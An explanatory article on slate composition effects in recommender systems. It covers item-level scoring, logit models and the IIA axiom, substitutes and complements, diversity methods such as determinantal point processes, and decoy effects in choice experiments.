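# Slate composition effects in recommender systems

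## What does a recommender assume when it scores items one at a time?

Slate composition effects are changes in how people respond to an item that are caused by the other items around it. A camera may draw fewer clicks beside a near-identical camera and more beside a bag that fits it. Recommender systems pick a few products, videos, songs or posts for each person from a catalogue that may hold millions. They usually show several items at once in a row, page or feed, and researchers call the items that a person sees together a slate. Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, define a slate slightly more strictly, as an ordered sequence of distinct items, and add that interactions between the items help determine how good the whole list is.

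Much of the software that fills slates today scores each item as if the person would see nothing else, although psychologists and economists were studying how people choose from sets of options long before online shops existed. This simplification is drastic, but it works better than one might expect.

### How a platform fills a slate

Large platforms recommend items in stages. Retrieval pulls some hundreds or thousands of candidates from the catalogue, and ranking scores each one. Many platforms then add re-ranking, which considers the best candidates as a group and settles the final list. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Predictions*, a study of Alibaba's Taobao shopping app, describe this sequence as typical in industry. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that each stage narrows the pool and applies a model that needs more computation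 to what remains, because the system must respond within a strict time limit.

An item-level model predicts a person's response to an item from the person and that item alone. A list-level model, as most re-rankers are, also takes the rest of the slate into account. Platforms with a good re-ranker still depend on item-level scoring at an earlier stage. *H2CE* (2026), a method for ranking places by distance, ratings and fit to a query, scores each place alone in its first pass, because comparing all the candidates with one another would take too much computation. Only the places that make the cut reach the second pass, which compares them. So an item that is worth showing mainly because of the items it would appear beside may be dropped before any model evaluates them together.

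The social network X, for example, publishes code for its "For You" feed. In the documentation for its May release, X (2026) describes a model that estimates the probability that a reader will like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. A post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. While the model scores one post, a mask hides the other candidates, so the score "doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch".

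X adjusts for composition only in a separate step, which lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the feed. The model's own predictions do not account for how readers react to repetition. X's 2025 code worked in much the same way. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that it took about 1,700 candidate posts per request, scored each with a weighted sum of predicted engagements, and then applied a series of multipliers (0.75, by default, for a post from an account the reader does not follow). The 2025 release omits the weights X uses in production, so outsiders know the form of the sum but not how much each kind of engagement counts.

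### Fixed probabilities and the additive slate

Suppose that each item has a fixed probability $p_i$ that this person will click it, whatever surrounds it. Suppose also that a click is worth $w_i$ to the platform: 1 if the platform only counts clicks, or a profit if it counts sales. The expected value of a slate $S$ is then

$$V(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, p_i$$

Under this assumption, the best slate of ten is the ten items with the highest $w_i p_i$, because replacing any item with a higher-scoring one left off the slate raises the total. Without the assumption, the platform has to search among whole slates, and there are about $2 \times 10^{32}$ ways to fill ten ordered slots from 1,700 candidates.

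(The assumption does not sit in the plus sign. Expected clicks always add up, even when items affect one another, because the expected total is the sum of each item's chance of a click *in that particular slate*. Zhang and colleagues object to independent scoring, and they too value a list by adding up per-item numbers. The special thing about the additive slate is that $p_i$ stays the same when the neighbours change.)

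Platforms like this approach because the scores are easy to compute and the model is easy to train. The system needs only 1,700 scores, which it can compute in parallel, and X points out that scores of this kind are "consistent and cacheable", so the system can store and reuse them. Every displayed item gives a labelled training example, clicked or not clicked, and a popular item appears in the log thousands of times, whereas a particular slate of ten rarely appears twice.

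Sorting only needs the order to be right. If a crowded page cuts every item's chances by the same fraction, all the predicted probabilities are wrong but the order is still correct.

*Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, compared two ways of ordering items on two public datasets. The quick method scored every candidate for every slot in one pass, regardless of which items it had already placed higher up. The slow method rescored the candidates after each placement. Against a random order, the quick method gained 15.8% on one dataset and 23.7% on the other. The slow one gained 18.3% and 33.3%, but needed roughly fifty and forty times as much arithmetic. Most of the gain therefore came without considering the items already placed. However, a separate model judged the lists, not people, and the quick method can use information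 about the whole candidate pool, which a pure item-level model cannot. Xu and colleagues also hold that sorting independent scores does not in general give the best page. An advertisement, for example, may change how people respond to the ordinary posts that follow it.

The score $p_i$ estimates the average response to an item over the neighbours it had in the log, because the model is trained on real slates but its input omits the neighbours. This average equals the person's standalone preference, meaning how likely they would be to choose the item if it appeared by itself, only if neighbours make no difference, which is uncertain.

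### One choice to share out: the logit model

Often a person wants one thing, such as a pair of shoes or the next video. Fixed probabilities then run into trouble, because nothing stops them from adding up to more than one. The logit model avoids this. It gives each option a strength $v_i$, gives the option of choosing nothing a strength $v_0$, and divides a single choice among them in proportion:

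$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{v_0 + \sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

If two items have strengths 2 and 1, and choosing nothing has strength 1, the total strength is 4. Adding a third item of strength 1 raises the total to 5.

| Option | Strength | Share with two items | Share with three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 2 | 50% | 40% |
| Second item | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| New item | 1 | – | 20% |
| Nothing | 1 | 25% | 20% |

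The new item takes a fifth of each existing item's share and a fifth of the share of people who would have chosen nothing. The first item is still twice as popular as the second.

Alone on the page, the first item would be chosen 2/3 of the time and the second 1/2. If those probabilities stayed fixed when both items were shown, they would add up to 1.17 expected choices from a person who makes at most one. The logit model gives a 75% chance that the person chooses one of the two.

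When items compete like this, sorting still gives the best slate if every choice is worth the same to the platform, because the chance that the person picks something rises with the total strength of the items on the page. If choices differ in value, sorting can fail. Suppose the first item earns a profit of 10 and there is one slot left. Candidate B has strength 1 and earns 3, while candidate C has strength 0.2 and earns 5. Scored alone, B has an expected profit of 1.50 and C only 0.83, so an item-level ranker picks B. But B draws more buyers away from the profitable first item, so the slate earns 5.75 with B and 6.56 with C.

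### Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and regularity

The constant 2 to 1 in the table follows from an axiom. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the share formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 started from the assumption that the odds between two options stay put when further options join them, and showed that the formula follows. The assumption goes by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, state it precisely: for any two options $i$ and $j$, and any two slates $S$ and $T$ that both contain them,

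$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{P(i \mid T)}{P(j \mid T)}$$

A platform that trains on some slates and then predicts responses to others needs an assumption that links them, and IIA is the simplest one. Seshadri and colleagues consider three options that people choose 80%, 10% and 10% of the time when all three are offered. Under IIA, those shares also determine how people would choose between any two of the options, so the favourite should beat either rival 8 times out of 9. In their more flexible model, which drops IIA, the same data are consistent with any result in the pairwise choices.

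This assumption also fails in some ordinary situations. In McFadden's classic example, people choose among a pony, a red bicycle and a blue bicycle, and the bicycles differ only in colour. When offered the pony and one bicycle, half take each. When offered the two bicycles, they also split evenly. When offered all three, half still choose the pony, and the two bicycles share the other half, so each gets 1/4. The logit model, with equal strengths, predicts a third each. Adding the blue bicycle has changed the odds between the pony and the red bicycle from 1:1 to 2:1.

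Even a more complex formula fails if it gives each option a single fixed strength, as McFadden explains, drawing on the psychologist Amos Tversky. In the set of three, the pony beats the red bicycle, so under such a formula the pony must be stronger. The blue bicycle should then do worse against the pony than against the red bicycle, yet it wins half the time against each. A single number per item can't account for the similarity between the two bicycles.

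Under regularity, a weaker assumption than IIA, adding an option never raises the probability that people choose an existing one. Every logit model with fixed strengths satisfies regularity, since a new option only makes the denominator larger. The bicycle example satisfies regularity but violates IIA, because adding the blue bicycle lowers the red one's probability from 1/2 to 1/4 and leaves the pony's at 1/2.

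We can infer more about people from a violation of regularity than from a violation of IIA. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking of the options and takes the highest one available. Adding an option can then only draw people away from what they would otherwise have taken. For example, nobody who prefers a bicycle to a pony would switch to the pony because a second bicycle was added. Such a group can easily violate IIA, because some options are similar and tastes vary, but it cannot violate regularity. If an option's share rises when another is added, someone's ranking has changed, or they have learned something from the new option.

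### Strengths that depend on the company

The remaining possibility is that the other items change how attractive an item is, so the fixed strength $v_i$ in the formula becomes $v_i(S)$, which depends on the slate $S$. If we add a third item of strength 0.2 to the earlier items with strengths 2 and 1, and it makes the first item look better, raising its strength from 2 to 3, the first item's share rises from 50% to 58%, which violates regularity. A decoy, an option that is worse than one of its neighbours in every respect, is supposed to work this way.

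Researchers call such changes in relative appeal context effects. A model that lets every item's strength vary freely from slate to slate can reproduce any pattern of choices, so it cannot predict choices from a slate it has not seen. For 20 items, Seshadri and colleagues count 19 free parameters in the ordinary logit model and 9,437,185 in the unrestricted version. Practical list-level models have to fall between these two extremes.

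### Position is a separate matter

None of the formulas so far accounts for an item's position on the page, which makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues worked with Taobao logs of 142 million slates of 20 items each. People saw only 1,652 million (58%) of the 2,836 million items in those slates, because they stopped scrolling before reaching the rest. They clicked about 2.1% of the items they saw (the click-through rate), or about 1.25% of all the items placed. *SurvEval* (2026) similarly splits a list's value into how far the person browses and how valuable each item is once they see it.

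A position effect results from swapping the places of the same items, while a composition effect results from changing an item's neighbours but keeping the item in its place. Xu and colleagues build this distinction into their model, with one term that scores an item for a slot and a second that corrects the score for the items above it.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their system to measure what each contributed. Given two lists, the full system picked the one that had received more clicks 85.7% of the time. This fell to 83.3% without the part that predicts how far people scroll, but only to 85.5% without the part that makes items in a list compete for clicks. The test mostly compared lists shown to different people, where predicting who scrolls a long way helps a great deal. Competition may matter more when choosing between two lists for the same person. In a 14-day live test on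 Taobao, the full system raised clicks by 0.70% and revenue by 3.67%, but that test did not measure the parts separately.

Composition can also affect whether people see an item at all. Zhang and colleagues note that people leave early partly because they dislike what they see, so a dull item in slot 3 lowers the chance that a user reaches slot 8. This is a composition effect that looks like a position effect. The two are hard to separate using ordinary browsing logs, because the same ranker chose both an item's neighbours and its slot.

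## How do items on the same list replace, complete or crowd one another?

### Substitutes

Two items are substitutes when the presence of one makes people less likely to choose the other. The logit model treats every pair of items as substitutes to the same degree, but real substitution varies from pair to pair. For example, a new running shoe takes buyers from other running shoes and hardly any from sandals.

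Economists usually illustrate the problem with a commuting version of McFadden's pony and bicycles. Half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds blue buses that are identical except for their color. The logit model makes the same error here as it did with the bicycles.

| Of every 100 commuters | Before | Sensible prediction | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
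| Car | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| Red bus | 50 | 25 | 33 |
| Blue bus | – | 25 | 33 |

The logit model therefore predicts that painting some of the buses a different color would make a third of drivers switch to the bus. A recommender that relies on this model makes the same mistake when a list includes two almost identical cameras. It predicts that the second camera will attract people who would otherwise have bought something else or nothing, when it mostly takes buyers from the first.

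EPFL's lecture slides *Nested logit models* address this by grouping similar options into nests. In effect, people choose first between car and bus, then between a red bus and a blue one. The modeller estimates from data a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how alike the options in a nest are. At 1 the model is the ordinary logit and the car gets a third of the choices. At 0.5 the car gets 41%, and as the parameter approaches 0 its share approaches half. The drawback is that each option belongs to exactly one nest, and somebody has to define the nests beforehand, which is hard for a catalogue of a million items.

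Differences between people can also explain some of the substitution between similar items. Suppose half the commuters would never take a bus and the other half would never drive. A separate logit model for each group then predicts 50% for the car and 25% for each of the two buses across the whole town, even though each group satisfies IIA. So a recommender with good estimates of personal taste may get substitution roughly right on average, but it will still be wrong about a commuter who is undecided between driving and taking the bus.

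### Complements and baskets

Complements are items that raise one another's value. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (Alvarez, Kallumadi and colleagues, 2026) defines substitutes and complements by function. Two products are substitutes if they do the same job, like two models of television, and complements if they do different jobs together, like a television and a games console.

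Whether a shopper wants substitutes or complements depends on their stage in the purchase. Someone choosing a television wants a page of substitutes, but probably won't after buying one. A slate can also involve both relations. After somebody buys a camera, five recommended camera bags complement the camera and substitute for one another.

Items can complement one another only if people can choose more than one. When people pick one video to watch next, the shares of all the options, including choosing nothing, add up to 100%, so one video's share can rise only if another option's share falls. Shoppers can buy several items, so listing pasta and tomato sauce together can increase sales of both.

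A basket model therefore predicts what goes in next, given what is already in. Désir, Auriau and colleagues (2026), in *Better Capturing Interactions between Products in Retail*, give product $i$ a utility that depends on the basket $B$:

$$V(i \mid B) = V_{\text{pref}}(i) + \gamma_i \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\gamma_j$$

The first term covers the product's general popularity, its price and the store. In the second, $\gamma_i$ is a list of numbers the model learns for each product, and the dot multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds the results. This term is large when the product fits with the average of the products already in the basket. The logit formula then turns these utilities into probabilities, with $e^{V}$ as the strength.

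Désir and colleagues trained the model on over 100 million baskets from the supermarkets of Fortenova Group, a retailer in southeast Europe. The strongest complements it found for tomato sauce included pasta, bread and pizza dough. For a half-litre bottle of one soda, they included half-litre bottles of three rival sodas. Those sodas are substitutes by the functional definition, but the model learns from baskets, and people who buy drinks for several friends put rival sodas in the same basket.

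### Why co-purchase and co-view data are weak evidence

Joint purchases can mislead because, as the sodas show, people may buy two products for the same occasion even if the products don't complement each other. Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026), in *RecoAtlas*, list other reasons, including popularity, bundling and exposure. Best-sellers end up in the same baskets by chance. A shop that always displays two products side by side will sell them together, and its log will seem to confirm that they belong together. Alvarez and colleagues add that the most widely used public data of this kind, Amazon's lists of products often bought or viewed together, come from an internal algorithm that outsiders can't inspect. Counting only simultaneous purchases also misses the person who buys a console in June and a second controller in July.

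Joint views are just as ambiguous, because people open several competing televisions to compare them but also go from a television to a wall bracket.

Data on joint clicks have a more basic gap, because they omit items that were shown but not clicked. If a reader sees two articles and clicks only one, the visit adds nothing to the count of joint clicks, although such visits are the ones that reveal competition. Sakurai, Ogawa and Haseyama (2026), in *The Edge Spectrum of Choice-Derived Item Graphs*, measured how much this matters on two public news datasets. They fitted a logit model with personal strengths to the slates that readers saw, and used it to estimate how readily each article would gain another's clicks if the other were removed. They then compared each article's 50 closest neighbours on this measure with its 50 closest by joint clicks. The overlap was 0.014 on one dataset and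 0.044 on the other, which means the two lists shared roughly one article in 50 and four in 50.

The substitution estimates come from a model, not an experiment, so a mismatch with them doesn't prove that joint clicks are wrong. When Sakurai and colleagues used the estimates in a standard recommendation method, it did no better than it did with joint clicks. The method raises the scores of an item's neighbours, so if those neighbours are substitutes, it promotes articles that the reader has just passed over.

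A model can make the opposite error with items that never appear together, underestimating how well they complement each other. In a toy example, Désir and colleagues simulated shops selling badminton rackets and shuttlecocks, which customers often bought together. Each of three shops lacked one racket and one shuttlecock. A model that counted every product missing from a basket as rejected, even if the shop didn't stock it, underestimated how well some rackets and shuttlecocks went together. When the model counted only products on the shelves, its prediction error for a fully stocked shop fell from 1.43 to 1.26, close to the 1.25 of a model trained on fully stocked shops. On the real supermarket data, the error fell from 3.03 to 2.48.

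Désir and colleagues think that online shops may not need this correction. That seems doubtful for recommendations, because even if a shop has everything in stock, each visitor sees only a few slates and can't have rejected an item that never appeared on them.

### Swapping one item at random

An experiment avoids most of these problems. Everyone sees the same camera in the first slot. The second slot shows either a rival camera or a neutral item, such as a kettle, chosen at random, and the rest of the page stays the same. If the first camera gets fewer clicks beside the rival than beside the kettle, the two cameras are substitutes. If the camera sells more beside a camera bag than beside the kettle, the camera and the bag are complements. The test should count sales as well as clicks, because a bag could draw clicks away from the camera and still help to sell it.

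Replacing an item isolates its effect on the others better than adding one, because the page keeps its length and the other items keep their positions. In *Northern exposure*, Reiley, Li and Lewis (2010) ran a controlled experiment on the advertisements above ordinary search results and found, to their surprise, that extra rival ads tended to raise the click-through rate of the top ad. Extra ads also push the ordinary results, which compete with the top ad too, further down the page, so this finding isn't enough to conclude that rival ads are complements.

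A new element can also shift choices between two others. Edelman and Lai (2016), in *Design of Search Engine Services*, studied a natural experiment in which people who made similar searches saw different pages, some with Google's flight-search box placed prominently. The box raised clicks on paid listings by more than half and cut clicks on ordinary results by about the same number. Under IIA, the odds of choosing a paid listing over an ordinary one should not have changed.

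Random swaps require too many views to test every pair of items. At the 2.1% click-through rate that Zhang and colleagues saw on Taobao, detecting a 5% relative change takes around 300,000 views in each arm, by the usual sample-size formula, and a catalogue of only 1,000 items has almost 500,000 pairs. Platforms can run such tests on categories or on a few important pairs, but they have to use a model to estimate the rest.

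### Judging complements and whole sets

People can also judge how products relate. For the 2025 edition of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology, Alvarez and colleagues had assessors from the US standards agency NIST label 7,634 pairs of products as substitutes, complements or neither. The assessors found 54.2% of the pairs irrelevant and couldn't assess another 15.1%. All five systems tested were better at finding substitutes than complements. This fits the intuition that a program can find substitutes by looking for similar descriptions, but that this works less well for complements such as a guitar and a strap. However, a single team submitted all five systems, so the gap may partly reflect its methods.

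Aouali and colleagues test whole sets of items. In their example, a shopper who writes "I want to become a guitarist" needs a guitar, tuner, picks, strap, case and strings, not six good guitars. An item-level model has trouble with this request because each of the six guitars may match it better than a packet of strings does.

To build the benchmark, Aouali and colleagues collected groups of three to seven products that one person had bought, or had rated at least four stars on Amazon, within a week. A language model discarded groups without a common purpose and wrote a shopping request for each remaining group. The system being tested reads the request, searches the catalogue and proposes a set of the same size as the original group. Its score is the share of the original products that it finds.

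On 1,960 requests for musical instruments and accessories, a language model without search tools scored 0.88%. A fixed program that combined the search tools without a language model scored 4.42%, and a language model that could use the tools scored 11.61%. These scores understate how useful the sets were, since a suitable tuner of another brand counts as a miss. The benchmark also has the weakness of co-purchase data, which Aouali and colleagues treat as a proxy for complementarity rather than proof of it.

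### Variety as a property of the slate

Items can crowd one another even when users aren't choosing just one. The third thriller on a page usually adds less than the first, however good it is. A thriller is repetitive only because of the other items on the page, so a score computed for each item separately can't capture this effect.

The determinantal point process is a popular way to put quality and variety into one number. It comes from physics, where it describes particles that repel one another. For two items with qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$ and a similarity $s$ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical), the value of the pair is

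$$q_A^2\, q_B^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

This is the determinant of a two-by-two matrix with the squared qualities on the diagonal and $q_A q_B s$ in the other two cells. If each item is drawn as an arrow whose length is its quality, with a small angle between similar items and a right angle between unrelated ones, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram the two arrows form. That area is small when the arrows point in almost the same direction, even if both are long.

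Suppose a slate already contains item A, of quality 1.0, and has one slot left for either a near-copy of A or a weaker but different item.

| Candidate | Quality | Similarity to A | Sum of qualities | Determinant | Quality minus half the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Different item | 0.70 | 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The pair with the near-copy has a determinant of $1 \times 0.9025 \times 0.19 = 0.17$, while the pair with the different item has a much larger one, $1 \times 0.49 \times 0.99 = 0.49$. Adding up qualities would instead favor the near-copy. The near-copy's pair would have the larger determinant only if the near-copy's similarity to A were below about 0.68.

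The last column is a simple similarity penalty. The best-known version is maximal marginal relevance, and *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the pioneering method of its type. It fills the slate one slot at a time and lowers each candidate's score based on its similarity to the items already chosen, usually the most similar one. Here the penalty is half the similarity, and the method agrees with the determinant. With a penalty below about 0.31 times the similarity, it would choose the near-copy instead.

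The two methods can score longer slates differently. Consider a slate with a comedy, a thriller and a comedy-thriller, where the comedy-thriller has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others and those two have a similarity of 0. A penalty based on the closest item is the same for the comedy-thriller as for a film that is 0.71 similar to the comedy and unrelated to the thriller. With all qualities at 1, the determinant of the slate would be 0.5 with that other film, but it is zero with the comedy-thriller because the comedy-thriller is an even blend of the other two and adds no new direction.

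A determinantal point process built on film features gives a slate a value of zero if one film's features are a linear combination of the others', as when a comedy-thriller joins a comedy and a thriller. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, give this kind of overlap as a reason for looking at the whole set instead of at pairs. Zero seems harsh, though, since many people who like comedies and thrillers would be glad of the comedy-thriller. And if a system describes films by only ten features, every slate of eleven has a value of zero.

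Finding the set with the largest determinant is too slow for a live system, so Chen and colleagues start with the best item and keep adding whichever candidate raises the determinant most. In 99% of cases, their version chose 20 films from several hundred in under 2 milliseconds. They also added a parameter that weights quality against variety, and tested it by hiding one film that each Netflix user had liked and checking how high it ranked. The hidden film ranked highest when quality had a weight of about 0.7 and variety 0.3, so some variety helped even when the only aim was to predict a single film.

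Neither method can represent complements. In the determinant, similarity enters as $1 - s^2$, which is never more than 1, so it can lower a pair's value but never raise it. For example, the formula can't reward a guitar strap for appearing beside a guitar, and at best doesn't penalise it.

YouTube has tried a system, described in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), that starts from estimates of what the user came for and doesn't compare items at all.

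The system places one video, assumes that the person wasn't interested in it, revises its estimate and picks the next. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone wants music and a 40% chance that they want news, and that the best video of each kind satisfies half of the people who want that kind. The system places the music video first. Assuming that video fails, the chance that the person wanted music drops to 43%, so the news video goes second. The system's uncertainty about what the person wants makes the list varied, without any explicit reward for variety.

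### What happened in live tests

Chen and colleagues ran a four-week test in a movie recommender, with 5% of users in each group and eight films per slate. Compared with sorting by predicted relevance, the determinant method raised the number of titles watched by 1.33% and viewing time by 1.52%, while maximal marginal relevance raised them by 0.84% and 0.86%.

Tests on other video services also found that accounting for variety raised engagement. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a model that estimates how much a lack of variety lowers engagement with each item and adjusts the item's score accordingly. In a live test, it raised engagement by 1.7% and daily active users by 1.5%. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, report substantial short-term and long-term gains in engagement on YouTube's homepage. They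 also warn that recommendations can easily seem worse to users if the model measures variety differently from how users perceive it.

*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) studied the variety of skin tones in fashion and beauty pictures at Pinterest. It measured the share of requests for which every range of skin tones appeared near the top. The first method, which took the best picture from each range in turn, raised this measure by 250% in search, where engagement also rose, and by 270% in product recommendations, where engagement didn't change. In product recommendations, the determinant method, which also weighs quality, produced slightly less variety than taking turns, but the proportion of users who bought something rose by 1.3% and clicks and saves rose by more than 5%. These later gains came from giving up a little variety for better matches, so they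 aren't evidence that more variety increases purchases or engagement.

The clearest drop in clicks comes from pass Culture, a French government app that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on culture, such as books, cinema and theatre. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, tested two determinant methods on about 400,000 users for ten days. The click rate was 0.54% with the old system, 0.34% with a method that used both quality and variety, and 0.29% with one that ignored quality. The app's own diversity score, which rewards categories and venues new to the user, rose by 12% and 15% respectively.

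The fall of more than a third is much larger than any of the gains elsewhere, probably in large part because of the set-up. Chen and colleagues tuned the balance between quality and variety, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used the formula without a parameter for adjusting it. They also drew slates at random in proportion to their value, partly so that people would see something new on each visit. The version with quality scores did only somewhat better than the one without them, which suggests that quality had little weight, and Ibrahim and colleagues plan to increase that weight.

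### When variety serves the person

Variety both helps the user and increases clicks when the system doesn't know what the user wants. Wu and colleagues give the example of a search for "java", which could mean the programming language, the coffee or the island. A page with all three is more likely to contain the right answer. Someone comparing televisions already knows what they want, so a varied page hinders them.

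People can also want variety for its own sake, as with the Pinterest users who wanted to see people who looked like them. Silva and colleagues had participants compare the old and new results side by side, and used engagement only to check that the change had caused no problems.

The platform has its own reasons for showing varied slates. Chen and colleagues note that varied slates reveal new interests the platform can use later, and Wu and colleagues point out that they give more of a business's products a chance to be seen. Viewing time is a poor measure of whether viewers benefit too. An extra 1.52% could mean that people found better films, or that a change of genre kept them watching when they would otherwise have gone to bed. The number of daily active users is a little more informative, because people have to decide to come back, but some may do so out of habit.

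A system like *CAViaR*, which learns from engagement how much to penalize repetition, will supply only as much variety as engagement rewards. That would be the wrong amount for pass Culture, whose purpose is to broaden what young people do. Pass Culture's higher diversity score describes only what the app recommended. The ten-day test reported clicks rather than bookings, so it doesn't show whether the added diversity led anyone to go to the theatre.

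## How can an inferior option change the choice between two others?

An item that almost nobody wants can change how two other items compare, whereas substitutes, complements and near-copies affect their neighbors because people might want them too. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people choose among two or three products that differ in a couple of attributes, such as price and quality.

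### Four effects of a third option

Suppose a website offers two flights to the same city. The slow flight costs $200 and takes 12 hours. The quick flight costs $400 and takes 8 hours, so each hour saved costs $50. Half of travelers choose each flight. The website then adds a third flight.

| Effect | Added flight | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $450, 8 hours | The quick flight's share rises |
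| Compromise | $500, 6 hours | The quick flight gains on the slow one |
| Contrast | $700, 7 hours | The quick flight gains on the slow one |
| Similarity | $390, 8¼ hours | The quick flight loses more than the slow one |

In the attraction effect, the added flight is called the decoy. It takes as long as the quick flight but costs $50 more, so nobody has a reason to book it. It is four hours faster than the slow flight, though, so it isn't worse than that one in every respect. The quick flight is called the target, because the decoy should make people more likely to choose it, and the slow flight is called the competitor.

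The compromise effect can occur without an inferior option. The $500 flight saves two more hours at the same $50 an hour, so some travelers will book it. It also makes the quick flight the middle choice instead of the expensive one, and many people avoid extremes. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) mentions a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. If the restaurant adds a more expensive dish, the diner can order the one that used to be the most expensive.

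The contrast effect comes from the price of an improvement. The $700 flight saves one more hour for an extra $300, which makes $50 an hour look cheap and favors the quick flight. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates this with cars on which each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 or $7,000, and credits the idea to Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky. The $700 flight also puts the quick flight in the middle. To separate contrast from compromise, an experimenter would have to compare its effect with that of the $500 flight, which also puts the quick flight in the middle but charges the usual rate for the time saved.

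The similarity effect works as in the red and blue bus example. The $390 flight is about as good as the quick flight, so it takes most of its bookings from the quick flight. Attraction and similarity therefore have opposite effects on the quick flight's bookings, although both come from adding a similar option. The result depends on whether travelers see the new flight as clearly worse or as a reasonable alternative, so it is hard to predict how a near-copy will affect choices on a recommendation page.

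### The 1982 experiment

Huber and colleagues describe an experiment that refuted regularity. They quote a 1977 remark by Duncan Luce, whose axiom underlies the logit model, that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

In one experiment, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each product had two attributes, and each question offered two or three options. For the beers, students saw only the price of a six-pack and an average score from a blind tasting. The inferior option, or decoy, had different attribute values for different groups. Each of the two main options was the one the decoy was meant to favor in some groups, so a beer's general popularity could not produce the effect by itself.

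The table shows the beer question with the cheaper beer as the target. The last column gives the target's average gain from each type of decoy across all six products.

| Option | Price | Quality (0–100) | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | – |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | – |
| Range decoy | $1.80 | 40 | 13 points |
| Extreme range decoy | $1.80 | 30 | 13 points |
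| Range-frequency decoy | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |
| Frequency decoy | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |

Adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons, and by 9.2 percentage points on average. For example, one car's share rose from 44% to 66% when a range decoy was added. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys.

These gains rule out a very large family of models. Suppose each person gives every option a value $U$, made up of a fixed preference plus random noise, and picks the option with the highest value. For target $T$, competitor $C$ and decoy $D$,

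$$P(T \mid \{T,C,D\}) = P(U_T > U_C \text{ and } U_T > U_D) \le P(U_T > U_C) = P(T \mid \{T,C\})$$

To win among three options, the target has to beat both the competitor and the decoy, which can't happen more often than it beats the competitor alone. This limit holds whatever form the noise takes, even if similar options share some of it, as in the nested logit model.

In a second test, 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one, a much smaller gain than the 9 points found between groups. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 63% switched in the direction expected from the decoy.

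Huber and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments missed this effect because the options they added usually attracted plenty of choices themselves. An added option can make a similar option look better and still take more choices from it than it brings. The same will often happen in a shop, where even a mediocre product finds some buyers.

### Why a decoy might help

One explanation is that people judge a difference against the range of values they see. With only the two original flights, the $200 price gap covers the whole range. A decoy at $600 and 8 hours stretches the range to $400, so the gap covers only half of it and the quick flight seems less expensive. If this were the only cause, a more extreme decoy would help the quick flight more. But in 1982 the extreme range decoys did no better than the moderate ones, and Huber and colleagues concluded that something else must be involved.

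Decoys may instead change how much weight people put on each attribute. A flight at $400 and 10 hours adds a third travel time to the list, which could draw attention to speed, the quick flight's strong point. This is the frequency decoy from the 1982 experiment. It produced a gain of 4 points, which was the smallest of the four decoys and not statistically significant, so a change in weights probably isn't the main cause either.

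A decoy also gives people an easy reason to choose the target. To choose between $200 and four hours, they have to decide what an hour is worth, but they can see that the target is better than the decoy without deciding that. Frederick and colleagues quote other marketing researchers who think that decoys work because they provide "a compelling justification" for a purchase. If they are right, the effect should grow when people have to explain their choice and disappear when they don't notice that the decoy is worse. The range-frequency decoy differs from the target on both attributes, so it is harder to see that it is worse. Huber and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its weaker effect.

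Regret can also produce the effect, depending on how people add it up. Suppose travelers add up how much worse their choice would be than each other flight, on price and on time, and count an hour as $50. With only the slow and quick flights on the list, each has a regret of $200, because the slow flight takes four hours longer and the quick one costs $200 more. Adding the $450 decoy doesn't change the quick flight's regret, because the quick flight is no worse than the decoy on price or time. But the slow flight takes four hours longer than the decoy, so its regret doubles to $400. The same calculation also produces a compromise effect. If the $500 flight replaces the decoy, the regrets are $500 for the slow flight, $400 for the $500 flight and $300 for the quick flight, which is now the middle option.

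For the 1982 design, this tally predicts the same effect for moderate and extreme range decoys and half that effect for the other two decoys, which roughly matches the gains. But if travelers compare their choice only with the best price and the best time on the list, the decoy changes nothing, since it doesn't improve on either. So regret explains the effect only if people compare their choice with options they would never choose.

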